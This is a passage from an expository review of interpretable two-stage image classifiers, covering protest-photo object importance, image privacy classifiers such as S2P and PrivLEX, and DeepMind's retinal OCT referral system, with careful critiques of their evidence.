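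Unlike a heat map, which concerns one photograph, permutation importance is an average over thousands, so the value of 0.03 for flags can't explain why the classifier labelled the vigil a protest. To find that out, a researcher could set the vigil's "flag" entry to zero, run the second stage again and see whether the label changes. This is possible because the Center for Image Analysis in the Social Sciences has published the model weights. Its online demonstration covers only the first stage, returning the segmented image and the row of numbers.

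### Importance on memorised photographs

Because the drops in F1 are measured on the training photographs, they partly reflect rules that fit accidents of that set. The classifier does much worse on new photographs, so it must have learned some rules of this kind, and a shuffle disrupts them along with the useful ones.

If the label "protest" were assigned to the training photographs at random, a large enough set of trees could still learn most of the labels, because few photographs have exactly the same object areas. Shuffling the areas that the trees used would then sharply lower the F1 score on those photographs, so the objects would look important even though none of them would help to classify a new photograph.

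The real classifier is far from that case, since it does well above chance on new images. But memorisation might raise the importance of "person" more than that of other names. The area that people cover varies almost continuously between photographs, which makes it useful for singling out individual training images, whereas most photographs probably have a value of zero for "candle". How much of the 0.19 comes from memorisation is unknown. Repeating the shuffle on the test photographs would help to answer this, because memorised details don't help to classify them.

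It is reasonable to use training photographs to test what the finished classifier relies on when it sorts them. Scholz and colleagues conclude more broadly that the shuffles show which objects distinguish protest images from others. Scholz's dissertation, *Computer Vision for Protest Analysis* (2025), likewise lists persons, flags and signboards as important objects in protest images. The broader conclusion is plausible, but it needs evidence from photographs the classifier has not seen.

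People, flags, signboards and banners were again the four most important objects, in the same order, when the researchers repeated the analysis with high-certainty photographs. Doubtful labels therefore don't explain the ranking. Memorisation might still explain it, because the classifier again reached a perfect training score.

### Jackets, trousers and the people in them

Clothes cover large areas of protest photographs, but most kinds of clothing have little importance. Scholz and colleagues explain that clothes add little information once the classifier has information about the people. This is sensible, but low importance doesn't show that the classifier makes no use of clothes.

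In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs, 50 show a protest. Every protest photograph contains a person, a jacket and trousers, and the other 50 contain none of these objects. One classifier labels a photograph "protest" if it detects a person. Another does so if it detects at least two of the three objects. Both label all 100 photographs correctly. The table shows the average drop in F1 after different shuffles.

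| Shuffled values | Rule: a person is present | Rule: at least two of three objects |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Jacket | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trousers | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All three, moved together | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under the second rule, no object has any importance by itself, because the other two always outvote the shuffled one. But the classifier uses only these three objects. An importance of zero for "jacket" can therefore mean either that the classifier does not use jackets, or that it does but other objects can take their place.

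The overlap between people and clothes is looser in real photographs. A person's mask usually includes the jacket, but the segmenter can miss the jacket or find one hanging in a shop. The 0.19 for "person" shows that clothes can't fully replace people in this classifier. But it may understate how much the classifier learns from human figures, because the shuffle leaves all the clothing features unchanged.

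The same problem could affect the objects that protesters hold up. A sheet of cloth with a slogan might count as a banner, a flag or a poster, and the segmenter may find several of these in the same photograph. When the researchers shuffle "banner", the classifier can still use the other names. The separate drops in score for flags, signboards and banners add up to 0.06, but shuffling all three columns together might lower the score by much more.

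Shuffling related objects separately also creates rows that no photograph could produce. A row might have no people but a jacket covering a fifth of the image, or objects that together cover more than the whole image. The trees' training data contains no such rows, so some of the errors on them have little to do with real photographs. Shuffling related columns as a group avoids many of these combinations.

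### Kites among the important objects

Kites rank surprisingly high in the list of important objects. Scholz and colleagues report that when they repeated the analysis with high-certainty photographs, chairs took the place of kites and hats replaced cars, which implies that kites were among the ten most important objects in the main analysis. However, the chart for the repeated analysis still includes kites, in eighth place behind chairs, so chairs may have moved above kites without removing them from the list.

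The researchers don't explain what these kites are. They could well be flags or banners, which the segmenter could easily confuse with kites because both are coloured cloth against the sky. If so, the classifier is using a real visual cue, but the explanation mislabels it. Some of the importance that belongs to flags would also appear under "kite", which is another reason the value of 0.03 could be too low.

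But the kites could also be real. People fly kites on beaches and in parks, so a kite might help the classifier rule out a protest. Permutation importance doesn't distinguish evidence for a protest from evidence against one, because the F1 score falls when either kind is lost. Chairs may also help rule out a protest, since many photographs with chairs show restaurants or meetings. Posters might count as evidence for or against a protest, because they cover more of the images without protests.

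Settling the question would require looking at the photographs whose predicted label changes when the "kite" values are shuffled. If the masks in those photographs outline flags, the name is wrong. Scholz and colleagues instead argue that almost all the important objects are closely related to protest, and that this confirms the method is valid. Their argument relies on the names looking reasonable, but a reasonable name can still be attached to the wrong object.

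### What the human coder checked

The study does check some names directly. Scholz and colleagues drew 100 protest photographs at random from each of the ten countries and gave all 1,000 to one of their coders. For each photograph, she named up to three objects she considered most important for recognising the protest. She then saw the same photograph with the segmenter's masks, numbered but unnamed, and picked the mask that matched each object.

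She named 2,210 objects. The most frequent were people (776), flags (430), posters (216), signboards (195) and banners (118), followed by masks worn by protesters or others (97), police (84), a single person (69), fire (43) and "kid" (15).

The segmenter produced no matching mask for 141 of her objects (6.4%), including 24 posters, 22 people and 19 flags, although all three categories are in its vocabulary. The researchers then compared her names with the segmenter's. The names matched for 1,512 objects (68%), apart from small differences in spelling. When they also accepted broader and narrower terms, such as "person" for a child, 1,626 matched (74%).

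Under the lenient rule, 584 objects did not match. Of these, 141 had no mask. The segmenter had outlined the other 443, about one in five of all the objects the coder considered important, but labeled them differently from her. Her entries for police and fire, which have no LVIS category, could account for at most 127 of the 443. The segmenter's labels also repeatedly differed from hers for objects she took to be weapons.

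These figures are useful evidence about the first stage because they measure how often the segmenter finds and correctly names an object that a person considers important in a protest photograph. They don't measure how often it reports a flag where there is none, because the coder looked only for masks that matched her own choices. She also saw no photographs without a protest, where a misnamed object could cause a false alarm. With only one coder, it is impossible to tell how many mismatches a second person would have judged differently.

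Scholz and colleagues conclude that people and the segmenter largely use the same objects to classify protest images. However, the segmenter does not classify protests, and the coder never saw how the second stage used the segmenter's output. The evidence about the second stage is that the objects she recorded most often resemble the most important ones in the permutation test.

The coder and the classifier used similar cues but may have weighted them differently. The coder named people or a person 845 times, and flags, signboards or banners 743 times, so she relied on the two groups about equally. In the permutation test, "person" has an importance of 0.19, while flags, signboards and banners have a combined importance of 0.06. Counts of names and drops in F1 are different measures, and overlap between the three signs may have lowered their importance. Still, the classifier could depend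 much more on people than she did, and a list of its important objects would not show that difference.

A more direct test of what the classifier relies on would be to delete the coder's chosen objects from each photograph's row and count how many labels change. Repeating the test with other objects of similar size would show whether her choices affect the labels more than arbitrary ones do.

### Cars in Argentina and South Africa

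Scholz and colleagues also compared each object's importance in one country with its average across all ten. Posters stand out in Russia, where the photographs come from the summer of 2019, when protesters in Moscow demanded free elections to the city's parliament. Candles stand out in Lebanon, where people held vigils for Alaa Abou Fakhr, a protester whom security forces had shot, and women carried candles on marches.

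Cars matter in both Argentina and South Africa, but for different reasons. In Argentina in 2020, many people protested from their cars because quarantine rules required distancing. The South African photographs include the July 2021 riots after the imprisonment of former president Jacob Zuma, when people looted and burned cars and trucks. The name "car" therefore covers both vehicles that people protest from and vehicles that they destroy, which are different visual cues.

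The classifier's input doesn't separate the two uses. It records the total area of cars but not whether they are moving or burned out, and LVIS has no category for fire. The input also leaves out the country. A tree that tests whether cars cover more than 10% of an image applies the same test in Buenos Aires and Durban, although its later tests may involve different objects. Scholz and colleagues could tell the two uses apart because they knew the news from each country and looked at the photographs.

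Their account of the cars may still be incomplete, because the importance score doesn't show whether an object counts for or against a protest. Cars are among the three most frequent objects in the full set of Argentine photographs, which includes ordinary street scenes, so some of their importance might come from traffic that helps the classifier rule out a protest. In South Africa, the coding rules don't count a burned truck with nobody near it as a protest, so a large car without people could count against a protest there too. A first check would be to compare the area that cars occupy in protest and other photographs within each country.

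Some country scores also rest on small numbers of protest photographs. South Africa has about 212 in the training set, so a difference of 0.01 in F1 corresponds to roughly two missed protests and two false alarms. In both South Africa and Russia, the classifier's F1 score on new photographs is little more than half its training score. An object may therefore rank high in either country partly because the classifier memorised a few images.

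The results for posters, cars and candles were the same with high-certainty photographs, which makes labelling errors a less likely explanation. The events in each country also make the patterns believable. The comparison is most useful for deciding what to examine next. For example, a high score for cars gives a researcher a reason to look at what the cars are doing in the South African photographs.

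### Using the object lists without the classifier

Researchers can use the object lists without the second-stage classifier, for example to count flags in Lebanon and Chile or track the number of candles from day to day. Scholz and colleagues plot the three most frequent objects in each country before, during and after its wave of protest, but only as a demonstration. These plots need careful interpretation because the team chose many of the photographs for their high predicted chance of showing a protest.

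The lists are also easier to share than photographs. The *Protest Image Dataset* from the Center for Image Analysis in the Social Sciences includes a public table of images and detected objects, but the center withholds the photographs for data protection and copyright reasons. An end-to-end network's internal numbers could also be published, but a reader couldn't tell from them whether an image contains a flag. With the table, anyone can retrain the second stage or shuffle flags and banners together. Checking whether a "kite" is really a flag still requires the photographs, which political and computer scientists can request.

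The importance scores don't explain the vision transformer, which is the more accurate classifier. It works from pixels and can use flames, uniforms, the words on a sign or the way people stand, whether or not a detector has labels for them. On the test photographs, the transformer finds 431 more protests than the two-stage classifier, so the two-stage classifier misses at least 431 that the transformer finds. The scores can't explain how the transformer recognised those protests, because they describe the two-stage classifier, which gave the opposite answer. Even where both models classify a photograph as a protest, they may rely on different cues.

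A researcher who needs both accuracy and named objects could use the transformer to select protest photographs and the segmenter to identify the objects in them. This would produce a better collection for comparing flags or candles across countries, but it would not show why the transformer selected each photograph. To find that out, the researcher would have to test how the transformer's output changes with the objects in the image, as some studies of scene recognition attempt to do.

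## Private and public photographs

An image privacy classifier labels a photograph "private" or "public", usually so that software can warn people before they share a private one. Privacy is less clear-cut than whether a photograph shows a protest, because it depends on who is in the picture, where they are and how people would feel about strangers seeing it. In *Content-based Graph Privacy Advisor*, Stoidis and Cavallaro (2022) give the example of two photographs of a couple posing indoors. Annotators labelled one private and the other public, although both contain two people.

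### What the labels mean

Much of the research uses two collections of photographs, PrivacyAlert and the Image Privacy Dataset (IPD). PrivacyAlert has 6,793 images, 25% of them private. Its creators asked paid online workers to imagine that they had taken each photograph, knew the people in it and were about to post it. Three or five workers judged each image, and the creators merged the four possible answers into two labels.

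IPD has 34,562 images, 32% of them private. It combines two older collections that define privacy differently. In PicAlert, people marked a photograph as private if it belonged to someone's private sphere, such as a family portrait, or if it showed something they would not share with the whole world. In VISPR, annotators looked for 67 attributes, such as a passport, a face or a licence plate. IPD takes only private images from VISPR, so a classifier might raise its score by learning to recognise the kind of photograph found in VISPR.

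Xompero and Cavallaro (2025), in *Learning Privacy from Visual Entities*, warn that classifiers trained on these collections also learn their inconsistencies. For example, some photographs of children in PrivacyAlert are labelled public. Baranouskaya and Cavallaro (2023), in *Human-interpretable and deep features for image privacy classification*, examined PicAlert photographs on which people disagreed. Of these, 45% showed one person, 45% showed several people and 10% showed nobody. The presence of a person is therefore an important cue, but it often isn't enough to decide whether a photograph is private.

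Most of the results below are balanced accuracies. Balanced accuracy averages the share of private images that a classifier labels private and the share of public images it labels public. A classifier that gives every image the same label scores 50%.

### Graphs that connect objects to privacy

Several researchers have tried to make privacy classifiers explainable with graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. Graph-based Image Privacy (GIP), which Yang and colleagues published in 2020, has 80 nodes for the object names in COCO and two more for "private" and "public". The weight of the edge between an object and a label is the share of that label's training images that contain the object. If 600 of 1,000 private photographs contain a person, the edge between "person" and "private" has a weight of 0.6.

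For each new photograph, GIP fills the nodes with numbers. A graph neural network then updates each node several times, each time mixing in numbers from its neighbours. It also learns attention weights, which set how much each object contributes to each label. A final network uses the result to classify the photograph as "private" or "public". To explain the classification, a user can look at which objects have strong connections to the chosen label.

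However, each object node holds 4,096 unnamed numbers, not an object name or count. An image network computes these numbers from the pixels inside the object's box, and a second image network computes the numbers in the two label nodes from the whole photograph. Information from the pixels can therefore reach the label without passing through the named objects, so GIP is not a true two-stage classifier.

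Stoidis and Cavallaro simplified this design in their Graph Privacy Advisor (GPA). Its object nodes hold only counts, such as two people and one dog. Each label node starts with a single number that GPA computes from a network trained to recognise scenes. The edges are supposed to connect objects that appear together in at least one training photograph, so that the model can learn from combinations.

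Both models train the graph together with at least part of the image network, so a high score does not show whether the accuracy comes from the graph or the image network.

### Freezing the image networks

Xompero and Cavallaro separated the two contributions by retraining the models with the image networks frozen, so training changed only the remaining parts.

The results for GIP are hard to interpret. Trained as a whole, it had a balanced accuracy of 68.1% on PrivacyAlert. With both image networks frozen, it labelled almost every photograph private and scored 50.3%. With the networks still frozen, replacing the whole-image numbers in the label nodes with zeros raised the score to 70.9%. The numbers from the object boxes were evidently useful, so the collapse to 50.3% was a failure of training. On IPD, even the version trained as a whole collapsed.

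GPA allows a clearer comparison. Xompero and Cavallaro first trained the layer that converts scene scores into two numbers, then froze it and trained the graph. With GPA's original edges, the model gave every photograph the same label. They also found that the published code did not build the co-occurrence edges as described. Correcting the code did not help, because these edges connect objects only to each other, not to the label nodes. The model worked once they replaced them with GIP's edges between objects and labels.

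This repaired model has a balanced accuracy of 75.43% on PrivacyAlert, compared with 75.39% for the scene layer alone. Adding the graph and object counts to the scene layer yields one more correct label among the 1,796 test photographs. On IPD the scores are 81.08% and 80.45%, a difference of 18 correct labels among 6,912 photographs. Xompero and Cavallaro trained each model from a single random starting point, so even the larger difference could be due to chance.

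In the original GPA experiments, Stoidis and Cavallaro reported that adding object counts to the scene information raised the F1 score for private images from 0.53 to 0.60, which suggested that objects contributed to the classification. But Xompero and Cavallaro's scene layer reaches 0.63 by itself on a slightly different set of images. The earlier gain may therefore reflect a poorly trained scene-only model.

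This matters for interpretability because the graph was meant to explain the decision. The classifier is just as accurate without the graph or the object counts, so the graph's connections do not explain why it performs well. But a user might see a strong connection between "person" and "private" and conclude that the person made the photograph private. The graph could still change the labels of individual photographs, with gains and losses in accuracy that cancel out.

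Xompero and Cavallaro also replaced the scene numbers in GPA's label nodes with zeros or random values, and the model again gave every photograph the same label. They take this as evidence that the graph can't do the task alone. On IPD, the test is uninformative because they had also removed another layer, and without that layer the model gave every photograph the same label even when it received the real scene numbers.

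### A weighted sum of 365 scenes

The scene layer is a complete classifier, which Xompero and Cavallaro call S2P, for "scene to privacy". Its first stage is a frozen ResNet50 that other researchers had trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, such as a bathroom, a beach or a classroom. This network gives each photograph a score for each kind of place, so S2P is a concept bottleneck whose concepts are scenes.

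The second stage has one output for "private" and one for "public". Each output has a constant and one weight for each of the 365 scenes, which makes 365 × 2 + 2 = 732 trainable parameters. GPA has about 14,000 trainable parameters and GIP has about 515 million.

The second stage is even simpler than the number 732 suggests, because the probability of "private" depends only on the difference between the two outputs. If sᵢ is the score for scene i, wᵢ is the difference between its two weights and b is the difference between the two constants, then:

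z = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₃₆₅s₃₆₅

P(private) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose w for "bathroom" is 0.3 and z is 0, which gives a probability of 50%. If the bathroom score rises by 2 and nothing else changes, z becomes 0.6 and the probability rises to about 65%. A person can check each step, although adding up 365 products by hand is tedious. Leakage through the scene scores is still possible.

The table compares S2P with other classifiers that Xompero and Cavallaro tested. The counts for PrivacyAlert were calculated from the published recall and precision and the number of private photographs in its test set (450).

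| Classifier | Balanced accuracy, PrivacyAlert | Private images found | False alarms | Balanced accuracy, IPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object counts, small neural network | 73.8% | 318 | 311 | 74.7% |
| Scene scores, S2P | 75.4% | 284 | 166 | 80.5% |
| Scene scores and object counts, repaired GPA | 75.4% | 284 | 165 | 81.1% |
| Scene scores, support vector machine | 78.5% | 359 | 307 | 83.1% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet50 | 71.0% | 317 | 384 | 77.6% |

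Scenes are more useful than object counts on IPD, but the two are close on PrivacyAlert. On PrivacyAlert, the object-count model finds 34 more private photographs than the scene model but also raises 145 more false alarms. The support vector machine has a higher balanced accuracy than S2P. Both compute a weighted sum of the same 365 scores and differ in how they choose the weights, so neither the inputs nor the weighted-sum form explains S2P's lower accuracy.

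On PrivacyAlert, labelling a photograph private whenever the detector finds one or two people gives a balanced accuracy of 74.5%, slightly higher than that of the neural network that receives all 80 object counts. This rule finds 401 of the 450 private photographs but also labels 539 public ones as private.

The published IPD scores for such rules are below chance and seem to have the two labels reversed. By these scores, a rule that requires one or two people finds more private photographs than a rule that accepts any number, which is impossible. With the labels swapped, the rule that accepts any number of people would score about 71%.

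S2P classifies photographs from scene scores, which only incidentally indicate whether anyone is present. It labels some private photographs of a person on a beach or in a gym as public, apparently because it associates those places with public images. It makes the same error with a family sitting around a kitchen table. It also labels a public photograph of a toy toilet as private because it has learned to associate bathrooms with private images. A list of the highest scene scores would help a user understand the toilet error, but it would not show that the beach photograph was private because of the person.

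### Eight readable features and a stronger baseline

In the table, S2P beats the fine-tuned ResNet50, an end-to-end model. This is only weak evidence that the named stage doesn't reduce accuracy, because the fine-tuned network is a weak baseline. Its F1 score for private images is 0.55, whereas the PrivacyAlert paper reported 0.65 for the same design. Xompero and Cavallaro acknowledge that the difference could come from problems in reproducing the earlier training or from images that are no longer available.

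The 2023 experiments by Baranouskaya and Cavallaro include a stronger end-to-end model, a fine-tuned ResNet101 with an F1 score of 0.74 on PrivacyAlert, compared with 0.63 for S2P. The sets of available photographs differ slightly, but the 0.11 gap is too large to dismiss. A larger image network may account for part of it.

Baranouskaya and Cavallaro also proposed a short list of eight features that people can read:

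- Five ratings from a Google service give the likelihood that an image contains adult, racy, violent, medical or spoofed content.
- Two features give the number of people and the probability that any person is present.
- One feature gives the probability that the photograph was taken outdoors.

Logistic regression on these eight features has an F1 score of 0.665. It scores 0.675 on 2,048 deep features, which are unnamed numbers from a ResNet101 that was not fine-tuned for privacy. The eight named features can therefore replace thousands of general-purpose image features with little loss in F1, but they can't replace features tuned for the task. Adding them to the fine-tuned ResNet101 brought no improvement.

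The five content ratings alone also score 0.665, so the features for people and outdoor scenes add almost nothing. This reliance on the ratings makes the classifier less transparent than its short list of features suggests. "Racy" is easy to understand as a word, but the rating is a commercial system's judgement of whether an image is sexually suggestive, which is close to a judgement of whether someone would want to share it. Much of the difficult reasoning happens in the first stage, where the user can't inspect it.

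### When the detector finds too little

A classifier that relies on objects also needs images with enough of them. Xompero and Cavallaro found that about 70% of PrivacyAlert images and 80% of IPD images have at most one detected object category. A single category can include several objects, so a portrait and a photograph of 20 people may both count as having one category.

All photographs in which the detector finds nothing get the same label, although most are public and some are private. If the detector finds only people, the second stage can use the number of people but has no other objects for context. A graph of relations between different objects helps little in either case, because the detector has not found two different kinds of object to relate.

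The shortage is partly due to the choice of detector. Xompero and Cavallaro used one that can name 80 kinds of object and kept only detections with a confidence of at least 0.6, while Scholz and colleagues accepted anything above 0.1 for protest photographs. A lower threshold or a larger vocabulary would lengthen the lists of detected objects.

In *The Impact of Abstract and Object Tags on Image Privacy Classification*, Baranouskaya and Cavallaro (2025) used a commercial system that chooses from thousands of words and can return up to 200 per image. Even when they required 25 abstract and 25 object words per image, they excluded only 5% of the PrivacyAlert photographs. These photographs usually contain plenty to describe, even when a detector with 80 categories finds one or none.

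### Abstract words and object words

In the 2025 experiment, Baranouskaya and Cavallaro tested whether concrete or abstract words are more useful for judging privacy. They separated the words using an existing set of ratings, in which people had scored words from 1 (highly abstract) to 5 (highly concrete). They treated words rated at least 4.75, such as "skin" and "people", as concrete and the rest as abstract. For each kind, they kept the 1,000 words most strongly associated with the privacy labels. They then trained small neural networks on 1 to 25 words per photograph.

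On PrivacyAlert, abstract words worked better than concrete ones when the descriptions were short. With up to five words, they led by an average of 4.1 percentage points in macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for private and public images. Five abstract words were about as useful as 11 concrete ones. From 13 words onwards, the two kinds performed about equally.

The result was different on VISPR, where an image counts as private if it contains any of the listed attributes, many of which are tied to visible things. Concrete and abstract words performed similarly from the start, and abstract words were slightly worse for descriptions of three to six words. This supports the idea that abstract words help most when the label is a subjective judgement.

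The division between abstract and concrete words is rough. "Kiss" and "actress" count as abstract because their ratings are 4.48 and 4.54, although both describe something a camera can record. "Football" counts as abstract but "soccer" as concrete. The experiment therefore compares words for physical things with a broad mixture of actions, roles, qualities and ideas.

A five-word explanation is easy to read, and at that length abstract words make the classifier more accurate than objects do. But abstract words are more subjective. Users can check whether a photograph shows "lingerie", but may disagree about whether it is "sexy". Longer lists of objects avoid some of this subjectivity without losing much accuracy, but they take more effort to read.

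### How one object changes a whole photograph

The experiments above test which names help a classifier, not how people weigh objects when they judge privacy. In *More than Meets the Eye*, Akcay, Rao and colleagues (2025) studied this with 92 participants and computer-generated images. The researchers added one or two background objects to each image's main subject (a face, a sheet of paper or a screen). Participants rated how comfortable they would be sharing the image, from 1 to 5.

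An image with only a face had an average rating of 3.13. Adding medicine reduced it to 1.65, while a tattoo or a landmark reduced it only to about 3. A signature or an address on paper had a much larger effect than a full name on paper. A classifier that only counted sensitive objects would miss these differences.

Participants were also more comfortable sharing a face in a café than in an office, by 0.81 points on average. The effect of the setting can't be separated from that of the person shown or the group of participants, because the café images showed a woman, the office images showed a man, and different participants rated the two sets.

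Some pairs of objects caused more discomfort than either object alone. Of 50 participants who rated a face with both a landmark and a tattoo, 14 gave this image a lower rating than the images with only one of the two. In other cases, one object largely determined the rating. When medicine appeared with another object, the rating matched that for medicine alone in 64 of 98 cases.

The scale may exaggerate this dominance. Medicine alone brings the average rating down to 1.65, and the lowest possible rating is 1, so a second object has little room to lower it further. The pairs are also unrepresentative because each participant saw only pairs that included the object they had ranked as least important. For this reason, Akcay and colleagues did not run significance tests on the pairs.

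If people do judge photographs this way, a second stage that assigns every object a fixed weight will sometimes be wrong, because it adds the full effect of a tattoo whether or not medicine is visible. A decision tree could first check for medicine and use the tattoo only if there is none. It would need training photographs with combinations of such objects, which are scarce when most object lists contain one category or none.

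### Legal concepts and vision-language models

Vision-language models can score concepts that an ordinary object detector does not cover. *PrivLEX* (Baranouskaya and Cavallaro, 2026) uses 131 kinds of personal data from a vocabulary based on European law, including "official ID", "income" and "political affiliation". CLIP, a vision-language model, measures how well the description of each kind fits a photograph. Logistic regression then predicts the privacy label from the 131 scores, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.

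On PrivacyAlert, PrivLEX has a balanced accuracy of 83.2%, the same as the best opaque classifier in the comparison. Its macro F1 is 82.9%, compared with 85.4% for that classifier. The true F1 gap is probably smaller, because the opaque classifier's reported F1 for private images is too high to be consistent with its listed precision and recall.

PrivLEX also beats GPT-4o, which received the annotators' instructions but no training examples. GPT-4o found 81% of the private images, but only 51% of the images it labelled private were actually private. This result is only weak evidence of how newer models would perform.

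PrivLEX nearly closes the accuracy gap, but its concept names are unreliable. To test how well CLIP recognizes such concepts, Baranouskaya and Cavallaro wrote similar legal-style descriptions for the attributes people had annotated in VISPR. The average precision was 14%, so about six out of seven detections of a typical attribute were wrong. Precision tends to be low for rare attributes, but some errors came from ambiguous wording. CLIP confused "residency" with a doctor's medical residency, and "digital fingerprint", which refers to device tracking, with the print of a finger.

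PrivLEX also leaves the size of the weights out of the explanation it shows users, which lists the concepts with the highest scores and whether each counts towards "private" or "public". A concept with a slightly lower score but a much larger weight could have had more influence without being listed. Ranking concepts by score times weight would explain the second stage more faithfully, although it would not correct the concept names.

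In *PriCBMs*, Pei, Sun and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o to write concepts for each type of privacy risk, then score them on both the whole photograph and separate regions. They report better results on two datasets than the competing methods they tested. Their system labels a photograph public only when it finds no privacy risk, so no concepts directly support a "public" label. If the system overlooks a small credit card, the user sees the same outcome as for a photograph with nothing sensitive in it.

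*Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) introduces 6,700 images with scores for how severely their visible attributes threaten privacy in combination. The most capable large vision-language models matched these scores well when given structured guidance, but they systematically underestimated risks from combinations of harmless details. A weighted sum like the one in PrivLEX can capture some of these risks, because two small weights may together push a photograph over the threshold for "private". But it can't represent a pair of details whose joint effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, unless the vocabulary has a name for the pair.

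## Retinal scans and poverty maps

The protest and privacy classifiers took most of their object names from collections of everyday photographs, whose labels omit some important things, such as fire. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam et al., 2018) describes a system for retinal scans in which eye specialists chose the names to fit the decision. The system made as few errors as an end-to-end network. *Generating Interpretable Poverty Maps using Object Detection in Satellite Images* (Ayush, Uzkent et al., 2020) reports that a two-stage system for Uganda outperformed its competitors, but the models compared did not receive the same images.

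### A tissue map of the retina

De Fauw and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London built a system that analyzes optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use reflected near-infrared light to build a three-dimensional image of the retina. The system classifies how soon a specialist should see the patient as urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only.

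The first stage is a segmentation network that assigns each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, one of 15 labels. The labels cover normal anatomy, signs of disease such as fluid under the retina, and faults in the scan such as those caused by a blink. Ophthalmologists outlined these regions by hand in 877 training scans, marking only about three of the 128 slices in each. This took about as much work as marking 21 whole scans.

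The second stage is another deep network, which receives the tissue map but not the scan. The researchers trained it on maps that the first stage produced from 14,884 scans of 7,621 patients. The labels came from patient records and from clinicians who reviewed the scans. The researchers trained five copies of each network and averaged the predictions from all 25 pairings.

### Clinicians and an end-to-end network

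De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 other patients. They determined the right decision for each patient from the full clinical records, including what doctors learned after the first visit. The system was wrong for 55 patients, an error rate of 5.5%.

Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same scans. The two best specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, and the other six clinicians made significantly more errors than the system. When the clinicians could also see a photograph of the back of the eye and the patient's notes, five of them did about as well as the system. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

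The researchers then trained an end-to-end network on the same 14,884 scans, with almost the same design as the second stage. Its error rate was also 5.5%, so the named stage did not measurably reduce accuracy. The test could have missed a small difference, because the researchers calculated that a competitor's error rate had to be below 3.9% or above 7.3% to differ significantly from the system's.

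Some details of the comparison favoured the two-stage system. It averaged 25 predictions, while the end-to-end version averaged five and reused training settings that the researchers had chosen for tissue maps. The two-stage system also had the 877 hand-marked scans. A more carefully tuned end-to-end network might therefore have done better. The researchers argue for their two-stage design partly because end-to-end networks typically need millions of labelled scans. The tie weakens that argument, because their end-to-end network matched the two-stage system with fewer than 15,000.

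### Position and shape in the tissue map

The named stage loses so little partly because the specialists chose tissue names that distinguish all the diagnoses relevant to the referral, and partly because the map keeps the position and shape of each tissue. The second stage receives a grid of 300 × 350 × 43 positions, or about 4.5 million, each with a tissue name. The count and area rows used for protest photographs would reduce the same scan to 15 volumes.

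None of the 15 names refers to a macular hole, a gap at the centre of the retina, yet the system detects these holes almost perfectly. De Fauw and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a scan with the condition scores higher than one without it. The AUC was 100.0% for holes that go all the way through the retina and 99.9% for holes that go only part of the way. There were only 46 and 31 such cases, respectively, and the majority vote of the eight clinicians was taken as the correct answer.

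A small hole appears on the map as a break in the retinal layer, but it would hardly change the total volume of retina, so a list of volumes would probably not reveal it. The same applies to geographic atrophy, in which patches of a thin supporting layer disappear. The AUC for geographic atrophy was 99.0%. A short vocabulary can therefore describe many conditions if the second stage also receives the arrangement of the named parts.

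The drawback is that the second stage must be able to process millions of inputs, and in this system it is a deep network that nobody can follow step by step. The exceptions are two diagnoses, drusen (deposits beneath the retina) and epiretinal membrane (a film on its surface). For these, the system uses the measured volume of the matching tissue as the score, a rule that a clinician can easily follow. These two diagnoses also had the lowest AUCs of the ten, 97.4% and 96.6%, although they might simply be harder to recognise.

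The map gives each voxel only one label, so it can't record a property such as inflammation as well as the tissue type. De Fauw and colleagues suggest adding continuous values for such properties. This could extend the method to other diseases, but a clinician would find a numerical inflammation score harder to check than the outline of a pocket of fluid.

### Replacing one stage for a new scanner

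All the results so far come from Topcon scanners. De Fauw and colleagues also tested the system on scans from a Heidelberg Spectralis, which have higher contrast and show the tissue below the retina more clearly. The segmentation network mislabeled some of this tissue as extra retinal layers, and the system made the wrong referral decision for almost half the patients.

The researchers then retrained only the first stage, the segmentation network. Ophthalmologists marked 527 slices from 152 Spectralis scans, and the network was trained on these and the original Topcon scans, with separate early layers for each type of scanner. The table also includes a smaller trial with a third scanner, the Zeiss Cirrus. The error counts for the Cirrus and for the Spectralis before retraining are calculated from the published percentages.

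| Scanner | New hand-marked training scans | New training scans with referral labels | Wrong referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon | 877 | 14,884 | 55 of 997 (5.5%) |
| Spectralis, before retraining | 0 | 0 | 54 of 116 (46.6%) |
| Spectralis, after retraining | 152 | 0 | 4 of 116 (3.4%) |
| Cirrus, before retraining | 0 | 0 | 10 of 61 (16.4%) |
| Cirrus, after retraining | 6 | 0 | 6 of 61 (9.8%) |

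The Spectralis result is strong evidence that the second stage can be reused. With only 116 patients, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, but even 9% would be far below 46.6%. The researchers used another 112 Spectralis scans to choose settings. The paper lists these scans with referral decisions in one place and describes them as hand-marked in another, so referral labels from the new scanner may have contributed slightly to the result.

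De Fauw and colleagues report no test of an end-to-end network adapted to the same scanner. Marking 527 slices takes specialists a long time, whereas a referral decision may already be in a patient's record. If an end-to-end network could adapt from a few hundred Spectralis scans with referral labels, the two-stage design might save little work.

Newer segmentation networks can still fail on unfamiliar scans. *Multimodal foundation model and benchmark for comprehensive retinal OCT image analysis* (2025) trained several of them on one collection of retinal scans and tested them on another. MedSAM, a network built for medical segmentation, was second best on the original collection but worst on the new one. A hospital that changes its scanner would therefore need to check the first stage even with a newer network.

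### What a clinician can check

The system's viewer shows the tissue map beside the scan, along with the volume and thickness of each tissue. If a blurred scan produces a nonsensical map, the clinician can see this and ignore the recommendation. The viewer can also switch between the maps from the five segmentation networks, which differ most where the scan is ambiguous. This is useful because the eight clinicians all agreed on only 63.5% of cases, even with the photographs and notes.

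Even a correct map doesn't explain the referral. De Fauw and colleagues describe an 84-year-old man with geographic atrophy who needed only a routine referral. The system recognised the atrophy but recommended an urgent referral because of possible new blood vessels under the retina. The map shows bright material beneath the retina, which the researchers say is a sign that such vessels may have formed in the past. The material is a plausible reason for the error, but the second stage could have responded to something else in the map. Relabelling the material as normal tissue and running the second stage again would test whether it caused the error.

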